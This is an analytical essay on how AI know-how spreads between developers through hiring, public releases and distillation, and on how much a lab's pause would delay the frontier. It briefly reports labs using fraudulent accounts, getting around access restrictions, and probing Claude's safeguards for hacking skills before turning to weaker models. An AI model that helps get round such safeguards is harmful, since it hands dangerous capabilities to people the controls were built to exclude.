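Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, come closer to measuring a spillover. They studied 3,502 listed American companies between 2010 and 2023, of which 2,189 had hired AI workers from other employers. For each company they calculated an "AI pool", the average share of AI workers at its AI recruits' previous employers, weighted by the number of recruits from each. A company that hires three AI workers from a firm with 2% AI staff and one from a firm with 10% has a pool of 4%. They tested whether companies with a larger pool sold more than their own materials, capital and labour would predict.

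Wang and colleagues found a small positive contribution to sales of around 0.5%, compared with 2–3% in earlier studies of general IT staff. All the variables are logarithms, so if 0.5% is the coefficient, doubling the pool goes with about 0.35% more sales. They argue that this is a lot for so few people, since AI workers were only 0.2% of the workforce and IT workers about 2%. They say the effect is two to three times as large as that of IT workers, relative to their shares of the workforce, but their rounded figures give about 1.7 to 2.5 times.

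Better-run companies may hire from better places, and the main estimates can't rule this out because they compare different companies within an industry. "The Capabilities Commons" tries to address this by using two outside influences on hiring: how strictly the states where recruits came from enforced non-competes, and the AI pools of the companies that supplied the recruits. Both checks give a positive effect, but the estimates are so much larger than the main ones that the paper discusses only their direction. The second check also seems doubtful, because companies that exchange staff often share customers and do well in the same years.

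The gains went mainly to companies that hired from "flat and lean" employers, which have few layers of management and experiment often. Recruits from elsewhere brought little or no measurable benefit. Wang and colleagues think that flat and lean employers produce generalists who adapt more easily. However, they measure flatness by dividing the number of employees by the number of management levels, so an employer with 100,000 staff and ten levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 500 staff and five levels scores 100. Part of the gains may therefore come from hiring people from very large companies.

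Neither study provides much evidence about frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the period, so neither study counts a move from Google to one of them as a hire. The keywords don't distinguish an analyst at a bank from a person who ran the training of GPT-4. Both studies also measure financial results, and a lab could gain a year on its rivals in capabilities long before this affected its sales. The studies make it plausible that knowledge moves with people, but the effect at the frontier could be many times larger than 0.5%, or close to nothing for most hires.

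### Anthropic, Meta and Mistral

Individual cases address the question more directly, although none has a comparison. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after two to four years and started the company in 2021. They included Jared Kaplan, who had worked on OpenAI's scaling research, and several people who had helped build GPT-3. By the end of that year, Anthropic had trained language models with up to 52 billion parameters. It had to write its software from scratch, but it had people who knew what to build because they had done this before.

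The founders' experience probably saved Anthropic time, but others could build large models without it. EleutherAI, then mostly volunteers using donated computing, released a model with 20 billion parameters in early 2022. This suggests that the founders' experience saved Anthropic months rather than many years, though nobody has measured it. Their experience explains less of what Anthropic did later, when it had billions of dollars and hundreds of other researchers. OpenAI kept advancing too, and outsiders can't tell how easily it replaced the people it lost.

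Meta's hiring in 2025 looks more like a deliberate purchase of know-how. It reportedly offered leading researchers packages of $200 million to $500 million to join its new Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the former head of Scale AI. In October it cut more than 600 jobs in its AI division. The new group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta says it rebuilt its methods for initial training over nine months, and that the new methods match the capabilities of its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. The testing service Artificial Analysis, quoted by The Decoder, found that Meta had caught up with the leading models in a single release. Muse Spark still trailed on a test of work tasks, with 1,427 points against 1,648 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1,676 for GPT-5.4.

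The new hires probably sped up Meta's work, but there is no way to say by how much. The rebuilding began around the time they arrived, and a tenfold gain in about a year is faster than most estimates of ordinary software progress. But Meta had fallen behind, and a company in that position can catch up on several years of published improvements at once. The tenfold figure is Meta's own, from a curve fitted to small models. Meta attributes the gain to the model's design, the training procedure and better data, and doesn't mention the recruits. It was also investing heavily in data centres, and Fortune (2026) describes a separate unit that was building a "data engine" to improve the models.

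Researchers also move to smaller companies. Epoch AI gives the example of researchers going from OpenAI to Mistral AI, a French developer, but traces no individual move or its results. Mistral's three founders came from larger developers, one from DeepMind and two from Meta, where they had worked on the first LLaMA model. In September 2023, about five months after they started, they released a model with 7 billion parameters that beat Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 in Mistral's own tests. Their experience probably helped a great deal, because newcomers would have struggled to do this so quickly, even though Meta had published a good deal about how it trained LLaMA. It didn't take Mistral to the frontier, since the model was much weaker than GPT-4, which had come out six months earlier.

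### Moves towards compute

Researchers also move from smaller developers to larger ones, and from universities to industry, so job changes don't necessarily help followers catch up. Pay is one reason for these moves. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, and that the difference is still about twofold after adjusting for the cost of living. Among the listed companies that Li and colleagues studied, the 10% that received the most AI hires accounted for 55.8% of them in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. But the leaders changed. In the United States, about 27% of the most central companies in the AI hiring network dropped out of that group each year, compared with fewer than 10% in the network for other jobs.

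The same pattern complicates claims about know-how leaking to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied in China as undergraduates, and treats high turnover as a way for knowledge to move between countries. But Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. These researchers mostly bring know-how into the United States.

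Know-how also goes out of date. Suppose a lab's methods become three times as efficient each year, which is within the usual range of estimates. A researcher who knows all of them and then spends a year on paid leave will join the new employer knowing methods a third as efficient as the old lab's current ones. If the rest of the field has improved at the same rate, the recruit may bring little that is new. Judgement about experiments and experience of large runs probably stay useful longer than knowledge of particular settings, but there is no good measurement of either.

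Finally, a new employer needs enough compute to use what a recruit knows. Epoch AI doubts that spillovers of any kind could make up for a tenfold disadvantage. As a rough guide to their size, it cites a study in which a firm's market value rose by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. Methods that help mainly at large scale, and knowledge of how to keep a training run stable on 50,000 chips, are of limited use at a company that has 2,000. The same researcher can be worth far more to Meta than to Mistral, which helps explain why Meta is willing to pay so much more.

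## What a released model gives to rivals

A developer can also learn from a rival's model without hiring anyone who built it. When the model comes out, the developer learns that a certain kind of progress is possible. If the rival sells access to the model, the developer can save the model's answers and train its own model on them.

### Knowing that something works

Before a lab starts a research project, it has to guess whether the idea will work. If a project would cost 20 and be worth 100 if successful, a 10% chance of success gives an expected gain of $0.1 \times 100 - 20 = -10$, so the lab will probably spend the money on something else. If a rival then releases a model that clearly does what the project was meant to achieve, the lab might raise its estimate to 70%. The expected gain would then be $+50$, even though the lab has learned nothing about the method. Epoch AI compares this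 to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister first did in 1954.

OpenAI's o1 is the best-known case among language models. In its September 2024 announcement, OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in a long chain of thought, which the model writes out before it answers. It also published graphs showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not publish the details of its training method, and it hid the raw chain of thought from users. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model that November, Alibaba about a week later, and Google in December. By the end of January 2025, DeepSeek had released R1, and Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, had released Kimi k1.5.

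These dates are a poor guide to how long the copying took. OpenAI had probably finished o1 before it announced the model, which would make the true lag longer. But Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had reimplemented the idea about two weeks after the announcement, though Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025.

The announcement also didn't always save followers from trying methods that failed. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes two approaches that didn't work well enough: training a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, and searching through many possible next steps. A simpler approach worked, which was reinforcement learning that mostly rewarded correct final answers. DeepSeek had published GRPO, its method for this, seven months before o1 came out, and had already used it on maths problems. It was heading in this direction anyway, and o1 may mainly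 have persuaded it to spend more. Several labs followed within four months, which could mean either that the release helped them a great deal or that they were nearly there already and OpenAI sped them up very little.

AlphaFold 2 is better evidence, because for more than seven months outsiders knew little about it beyond an outline and the fact that it worked. DeepMind's results in CASP14, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, became public at the end of November 2020. Its full paper appeared on 15 July 2021, the same day as the paper on RoseTTAFold, an academic system that performed nearly as well. According to Epoch AI, RoseTTAFold's developers knew that DeepMind's network predicted a three-dimensional structure directly from sets of related protein sequences, that it used attention, and that one component handled rotated molecules consistently. They didn't know the exact architecture,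 what errors the training penalised, or the other training innovations.

RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2% on a measure of how well predicted protein shapes match real ones, according to figures Epoch AI read off a graph. Epoch AI also estimates that RoseTTAFold needed about half as much training compute, so the ten-point gap reflects some mixture of missing details and less compute. Nobody could query AlphaFold 2 during those months, which rules out distillation. But the academics came from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had worked on protein structure for more than two decades. A group without that background would have learned much less from the same hints.

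### ChatGPT and the money that followed

ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 showed OpenAI's rivals and investors how many people wanted a chatbot of this kind. By a widely quoted estimate, it had 100 million monthly users after two months. The launch gave rivals little technical information. OpenAI had described the main training method, learning from people's ratings of answers, in a paper earlier that year, and Google already had a similar chatbot that it hadn't released to the public.

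In January 2023 Microsoft reportedly agreed to put another $10 billion into OpenAI. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February and Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March. Mistral, xAI, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek all started as companies that year. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, roughly eight times the 2022 figure, even though total private investment in AI fell. So investors were moving money towards the kind of product that OpenAI had just shown to be popular.

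ChatGPT was only one cause of this investment. Image generators had attracted investors in 2022, GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and a few large deals make up a good part of the total. Someone else would probably have released a popular chatbot before long. Still, if the launch brought the investment forward by even a year, it may have sped up the field more than most technical papers did, because the money paid for chips and researchers at many companies at once.

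### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer writes or generates many prompts in the area it wants to improve, such as repairing software. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It throws out the wrong or badly written ones, often using a program to check them. Then it trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. Usually it then trains the student further by reinforcement learning.

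It may seem odd that a model can pick up an ability from another model's text. But a language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and these probabilities reflect everything it has learned. In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match them directly. If the teacher gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and the student gives it $q(v)$, training minimises

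$$-\sum_v p(v)\,\log q(v),$$

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A customer of a commercial model normally sees only the token the model picked, so the student can only minimise $-\log q(v)$ for that one token. However, the teacher picks each token with probability $p(v)$. Averaged over many answers, the customer's version comes to the same sum. Saved text therefore pulls the student towards the same target, but with more noise, so the developer needs more of it.

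Written-out reasoning is much more useful for distillation than a bare answer. If the teacher model replies "42", the student can learn one fact about one problem, but 5,000 tokens of working give it 5,000 examples of what a good solver does next, including when to check a result or give up on an approach. This is why developers hide their models' chains of thought. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that fear of distillation was probably why Google stopped showing users the reasoning of its Gemini models.

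*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes three uses of a teacher model besides imitation. A developer can have the stronger model invent new practice tasks, remove errors and duplicates from training data, or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks most distillation is fairly dull work in which a developer uses many tokens of a model's output to turn existing data into a small amount of very good data. He also points out that a developer who buys this output is in effect renting the seller's chips. For a company that can't buy enough chips of its own, this may be worthwhile even if the teacher is only slightly better than the student.

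A teacher's text is of limited use in reinforcement learning because the student has to learn from its own attempts. A stronger model's attempts don't show which of the student's habits lead to mistakes. Generating the student's attempts takes most of the compute, and the developer has to pay for it. But a student that never succeeds has no successes to learn from, and distillation can help by raising its success rate first. Suppose a student solves a certain task 1% of the time and makes 16 attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or about 15%, so most of the compute is wasted. If fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions first raises the success rate to 20%, the chance becomes 97%. Without a teacher, the developer could still reach 97%, but at the start it would need about 355 attempts at that task, more than twenty times as many.

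Developers commonly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers do something similar. A distilled model can even outperform a larger model from the family it was distilled from. Lambert recalls a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was better than the larger Claude Opus on sale, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from internal versions of Opus. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission, which the sellers' terms of service have long prohibited.

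### What DeepSeek's students kept

When DeepSeek released R1, it also released six smaller models distilled from it. Four started as versions of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open-weight model, and two as versions of Meta's Llama. DeepSeek fine-tuned all six on about 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI estimates came to around 4 billion tokens, very little by the standards of language models. DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on saved text, though Epoch AI's essay says that DeepSeek used R1's full output probabilities. A customer could fine-tune on saved text from any model whose reasoning it can see. The table compares R1 with the four Qwen-based models.

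| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so the 32B student is about a twentieth of its size, even though the table shows similar active parameter counts for the two models.

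How much of the teacher's performance a student keeps depends heavily on the test. The smallest student gets 86% of the teacher's score on MATH, a set of competition problems that strong models had nearly mastered by then, but only 36% on AIME, a harder competition. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions with four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%. The teacher scores 46.5 points above that level, the 32B student 37.1 and the smallest only 8.8. Testing only on MATH would therefore greatly understate how much ability is lost when a model is distilled into a much smaller one.

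The comparison is imperfect because the two smallest students started from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised in maths. With ordinary starting points, they would probably have lost even more on the maths tests. All four students also started with general knowledge from their initial training on trillions of tokens, which Alibaba had already paid for.

DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone, without R1's examples. That version scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled one. For a model of this size, copying a good teacher took less compute and worked better than learning by trial and error. A larger model depends less on such help. R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1, learned to reason through reinforcement learning with no examples to imitate, and reached 71.0% on AIME.

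### Anthropic's accusations

Since February 2026 Anthropic has published figures on what it calls distillation attacks against Claude. Outsiders can't check these figures, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter limits on chip exports to China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and Claude's reply) to three Chinese labs, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

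Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much larger numbers. The numbers cover different periods, so the table also gives a rough daily rate, which assumes that "between May and July" covers all three months.

| Lab | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
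| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu AI | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a letter to American lawmakers that gives an earlier count for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June. This count overlaps with the one in the table, so the two shouldn't be added together.

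The totals don't show how much Claude text ended up in anyone's training data. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude for other AI research, including model architecture, and that Zhipu AI used it mainly to clean up reasoning it had already collected. It also says that Moonshot AI passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the replies as coming from its own Kimi model, and that DeepSeek did something similar. According to Anthropic, both companies saved at least some of these exchanges for training. If this is true, some people who compared Chinese models with Claude were unknowingly getting Claude's replies from both.

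Other American organisations have made similar accusations. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). These accusations make it less likely that Anthropic invented or badly misread the campaigns, although the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the American companies.

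Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment at the time. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and says that the whole industry uses distillation. He is right about the industry, but that doesn't answer the charge of using false accounts. He also isn't a neutral expert, since Anthropic's September report accuses SenseTime too, in its case of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude.

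Anthropic says it looks for patterns of use that suggest distillation, tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can ban them together, and requires some users to prove their identity. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and a later change makes it harder to trick the model into revealing the rest. Anthropic reports that Zhipu AI tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up after running into its safeguards. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, whose safeguards it considered weaker.

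It is hard to tell how well these measures work overall. The numbers rose sharply between February and September, but this may be because Anthropic got better at detecting campaigns, because the labs stepped them up, or both. When Anthropic banned one set of accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to another. Labs reach Claude mainly through resellers, who also serve students, programmers and other ordinary customers in China and can sell records of these customers' conversations. Uren expects American efforts against this market to have little effect because it is too profitable. According to CNAS, developers that sell through cloud providers may also miss signs of distillation. Amazon, for instance, promises its cloud customers not to share their prompts with the model's developer.

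The surest defence against distillation is not to sell access to the model. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. Lambert expects that no leading lab will stop selling access altogether, because these sales are a basic part of their business.

### How much it matters

In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho tentatively guesses that distillation lets a lab get very close to a frontier model's broad capabilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. If a leader has ten times a follower's compute and distillation cuts the follower's compute needs to a third, the leader's advantage in effective compute shrinks to about threefold.

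Ho admits that his evidence is thin. The R1 students saved several-fold on compute on GPQA and far more on MATH, so he looked for broader comparisons. Ai2's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training recipe, so he treats a sixfold saving as the upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini plausibly has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, and people who compared the two preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, but OpenAI's mini models do worse when they have to recall a lot of facts. Ho doesn't know how the savings in training tokens or parameters translate into compute.

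Lambert thinks distillation can help Chinese labs but doubts that it is crucial to what they achieve. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that the February campaigns totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's later training meaningfully. For comparison, Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for fine-tuning. But he considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, and he warned that training on text from a stronger model sometimes makes the student model worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand.

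Lambert wrote this in February, and later figures weaken part of his case. On his assumption, DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July come to 120 to 300 billion tokens, and Alibaba's 151 million come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion. If Anthropic's count is right, DeepSeek's use is no longer negligible. His point about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on the count, because even trillions of tokens from Claude can't replace the student model's own attempts.

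Beren Millidge, whose company also distils other developers' models, thinks distillation matters even less. He argues that the big gains come from reinforcement learning, that a teacher model's examples mainly give this training a good start, and that the hard part is building varied practice tasks that a model can't cheat on. R1-Zero is evidence for this, since it made most of the gains without such examples. He also thinks Chinese labs could do what American labs do and pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, since China has plenty of suitable experts. On this view, Chinese labs use Claude because it is cheaper and more convenient, and would lose some efficiency without it.

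CNAS disagrees on this point. China's industry for expert data and practice tasks is weak, and CNAS takes this as a sign that the country's labs depend on American models. It could also mean that the labs didn't need such an industry while distillation was cheap. CNAS also argues that capable companies in a fierce market wouldn't invest so much in distillation if they didn't benefit from it. This shows that they expect some benefit, but not that they expect a large one. According to Uren, Chinese customers can buy access to Claude through resellers for as little as 10–30% of the official price, and at that price even a modest improvement would be worth buying.

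Anthropic's *2028* (2026) names distillation and access to American chips despite the export controls as two workarounds that have kept Chinese labs close to the frontier. The chip access makes the effect of distillation harder to assess, because a lab that catches up may have had more chips than outsiders thought. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, call for trade restrictions and sanctions against the labs but concede that the size of the effect is "unclear and disputed". They compare the situation to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when Americans overestimated Soviet strength. If people overlook distillation, they may likewise overestimate what Chinese labs could do without it.

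CNAS could be right about security even if Lambert and Millidge are right about competition. A student model can copy a capability without the safeguards the original developer built around it, and one dangerous skill in an open-weight model may do harm even if the model is mediocre at everything else. Anthropic says its research found that distilled models can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. That would be one of the strongest reasons for concern, but Anthropic's report gives no numbers and doesn't describe the experiments.

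A lab could settle much of the dispute about capabilities by training the same model twice, once with a teacher's text and once without, and putting both versions through the same reinforcement learning. CNAS says that doing this at full scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. Smaller experiments are feasible, and DeepSeek's comparison at 32 billion parameters was close to one. But it left out the reinforcement learning that would normally follow distillation, and Millidge and CNAS would predict different results from that step. If Millidge is right, the two versions should perform similarly after enough reinforcement learning. If Chinese labs depend on distillation as CNAS believes, a large gap should remain, including on tests that neither the prompts nor the practice tasks covered.

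The version without Claude's text should also get whatever the lab would have used instead, such as solutions from paid experts or an open-weight model. Otherwise the experiment would measure the value of having any teacher, which is larger than what Claude's release added. That added value probably shrinks with time. Lambert expected Claude's lead in long tasks that use software tools to fade within months, and noted that labs wanting help with maths already had plenty of models to choose from.

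Better countermeasures against distillation could provide evidence of how much it matters. If a lab lost access to the leading closed models and its next model improved as fast as before, distillation would look much less important. If its progress slowed mainly in the skills it had been distilling, CNAS's view would gain support. Observers would need to know that the lab had really lost access and that its chip supply had stayed about the same, and at present they usually know neither.

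## How much one developer speeds up the field

Papers, recruits and saved model outputs all carry some of a developer's work to its rivals. How much the field would lose if that developer stopped depends on how much of its work reaches them. Two extreme cases, one where labs share everything they find and one where they share nothing, make that loss easier to estimate.

### If labs shared everything

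Suppose every lab adds its discoveries to a single stock of software that all labs use. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research builds on earlier research. A version of it for AI is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \theta\,R^{\lambda}\,S^{1-\beta}.$$

$S$ is the quality of the software, and $dS/dt$ is the speed at which it improves. $S$ doubles when reaching a given capability takes half as much training compute. $R$ is the research input of all labs together, meaning their researchers and the computing power they use for experiments. The constant $\theta$ converts research into progress. The exponent $\beta$ describes how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. A constant research effort improves the software by the same percentage every year if $\beta$ is 0, but that percentage falls over time if $\beta$ is greater than 0.

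The exponent $\lambda$ accounts for duplicated work. If it were 1, doubling the research would double the speed of progress. But labs often test the same ideas without knowing it, so $\lambda$ is probably below 1. At 0.5, doubling the research raises the speed by only about 41%. There is no good measurement of $\lambda$ for AI.

Suppose that a lab with 30% of all research stops working on capabilities, and that $\lambda$ is 0.5. Both numbers are illustrative. The field's speed falls to $0.7^{0.5}$, or about 0.84, of what it was. In 12 months the field makes about 10 months of progress, so it ends the year about two months behind. If rivals absorb half of the lab's staff and compute, total research falls by only 15% and the delay is about one month. If instead $\lambda$ is 1 and rivals absorb none of the staff or compute, the delay is 3.6 months.

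The exponent $\beta$ plays no part in this calculation. Rearranging the equation and adding up progress over time gives

$$S^{\beta} = S_0^{\beta} + \beta\theta \int R^{\lambda}\,dt,$$

where $S_0$ is the starting level. The software therefore depends only on the total of $R^{\lambda}$ so far. A field that works at 84% of its speed for 12 months reaches the level it would otherwise have reached after 10, whatever the value of $\beta$.

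The two-month figure depends on research otherwise staying constant. If the field's research doubled every year, the delay after 12 months would be about 1.7 months. Two years after the lab's return, it would have shrunk to about 0.8 months, because the larger field would need less time to do the missing work.

The same equation gives an estimate for one researcher. If someone who does a small share $s$ of the field's research leaves, the field's speed falls by roughly $\lambda s$. In a field of 10,000 equally productive researchers, one who took a year off would delay progress by about 26 minutes. A researcher a hundred times as productive would delay it by nearly two days. These averages may mislead, because if a few ideas bring most of the gain, as Gundlach and colleagues found, most absences cause almost no delay and a very small number cause delays of months.

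The equation probably overstates a lab's importance, because capabilities also depend on training compute. If software and compute each supply half of the growth in effective compute, and the remaining labs keep enlarging their training runs as planned, a two-month delay in software delays overall progress by only one month. Epoch AI adds that in models of this kind, some of the progress attributed to research may come from using a few old discoveries in larger training runs. In that case, measured software progress would continue for a while even if all research stopped.

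### If labs shared nothing

At the other extreme, each lab uses only its own discoveries. If the leader and the runner-up advance at the same pace and the leader stops, the frontier stays where it is at most until the runner-up catches up, so the delay can't exceed the leader's lead. With a three-month lead, a one-month stop delays the frontier by one month, and a stop of three months or longer delays it by three months. The leader's share of the world's research makes no difference. A company with 60% of it and a two-month lead could delay the frontier by at most two months.

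Some leakage makes the delay longer. Let $\ell$ be the lead in months and $c$ the share of the runner-up's pace that comes from copying the leader. While the runner-up is catching up, it can still copy what the leader found before it stopped. After that it has nothing new to copy, so its pace falls to $1-c$. If the leader has been inactive for $T$ months, and $T$ is at least as long as the lead, the delay is

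$$D = \ell + c\,(T-\ell).$$

The table shows the delay to the frontier when the leader stops for 12 months.

| Leader's lead | Runner-up copies nothing | 10% of its pace comes from copying | 30% of its pace comes from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.0 months | 2.1 months | 4.3 months |
| 3 months | 3.0 months | 3.9 months | 5.7 months |
| 7 months | 7.0 months | 7.5 months | 8.5 months |

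The formula also covers the first extreme, where labs share everything. Nobody has a lead, so $\ell$ is 0. In the example with a 30% lab, $c$ is $1 - 0.84 = 0.16$, which gives the same two months as before.

Leaks keep the leader's lead short, which reduces the delay to the field if the leader stops work, but they also mean that the runner-up loses work it could have copied every month the stop continues. In a leaky field, the delay therefore keeps growing slowly for as long as the stop lasts, unless rivals hire the leader's people and replace what they used to copy. In a field with few leaks, a stop that lasts longer than the lead adds no further delay.

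Nobody has measured $c$ for any pair of AI labs. There is better evidence about leads.

### How long the leads are

Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top position changed hands four times in eight months, according to Epoch AI's scores for models released in 2025.

| Top model | Developer | First released | Score | Time until another company passed it |
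|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March | 144.0 | 3 weeks |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April | 146.8 | 12 weeks |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July | 147.4 | 4 weeks |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August | 150.0 | 15 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November | 154.0 | still first in mid-December |

The last column shows time at the top, which doesn't measure the size of a company's lead. A company could stay at the top for years with a one-week lead if it always released its next model just in time. OpenAI was at the top for 15 weeks with GPT-5 and its successors, but GPT-5 was only 2.6 points better than Grok 4. The best scores rose from 130 in June 2024 to 154 in November 2025, about 1.4 points a month, so 2.6 points is a little under two months of progress. Grok 4's lead over o3 was 0.7 points, about two weeks of progress, and the margins of error overlap so much that Grok 4 may not have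 been ahead at all.

Release dates can also be misleading. According to Epoch AI's table, OpenAI first presented o3 on 20 December 2024, almost four months before customers could use it. So when Google took first place in March 2025, OpenAI had already announced the model that would put it back in first place. The released version may have differed from the announced one, but Google's three weeks in first place are weak evidence that it was ever ahead in research.

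Leads among the top American companies still looked short in late 2026. On a different index, run by Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 59. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its pre-release assessment of Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so in November Google was offering about what Anthropic had offered roughly two months earlier.

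Chinese developers are further behind. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Estimates of the gap can be uncertain. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed seven and a half months earlier, in April. The margin of error for DeepSeek's score runs from 141.0, which would put it about a year behind, to 147.2, which would put it about five months behind.

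The lag between the best open-weight models and the frontier has varied. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average at about three months. In July 2025 Alibaba released the weights of a Qwen3 model that scored 145.3 in the table of scores, a little over three months after o3 had passed that level. By mid-December no open-weight model in the table had done better, so the lag had grown to about eight months. A follower's lag keeps growing until its next release, so a measurement taken just after a strong release understates its usual lag.

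If these leads are roughly right, and the runner-up gets up to 30% of its pace from copying, a leading American company that stopped for a year would delay the frontier by one to six months. If every American company stopped and no Chinese one did, the relevant lead would be the seven-month average, though the true figure could be much shorter or longer.

### How fast software improves

A two-month delay matters more when software is improving quickly. Epoch AI's essay on software progress collects estimates from Ho and colleagues (2024, 2025), Scher (2025), and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025). Each figure in the table is the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls in a year.

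| Estimate | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), alternative method | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Scher | 20× | 2× to 200× |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable. Scher's personal best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×, and he suggests that his answer could vary from day to day. The main range from Ho and colleagues in 2025 covers differences between families of models.

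One reason for the spread is that outsiders rarely know how much compute a developer used. They also need a test that stays useful for years, but models tend to master tests too quickly. Most of the data comes from the first stage of training, although developers have recently made large gains in the later stages.

The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues may also be wrong because it assumed that all labs have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption is false and could bias the result in either direction. Suppose a lab with poor methods needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain score, and a year later a better lab needs 10. Software would seem to have become ten times as efficient. But if the better lab could have reached that score with 20 units a year earlier, its software only became twice as efficient, and the remaining fivefold difference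 was between the two labs. By Whitfill's argument, true growth could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 paper estimated. If that refers to growth on a logarithmic scale, 3× a year would become about 1.13×.

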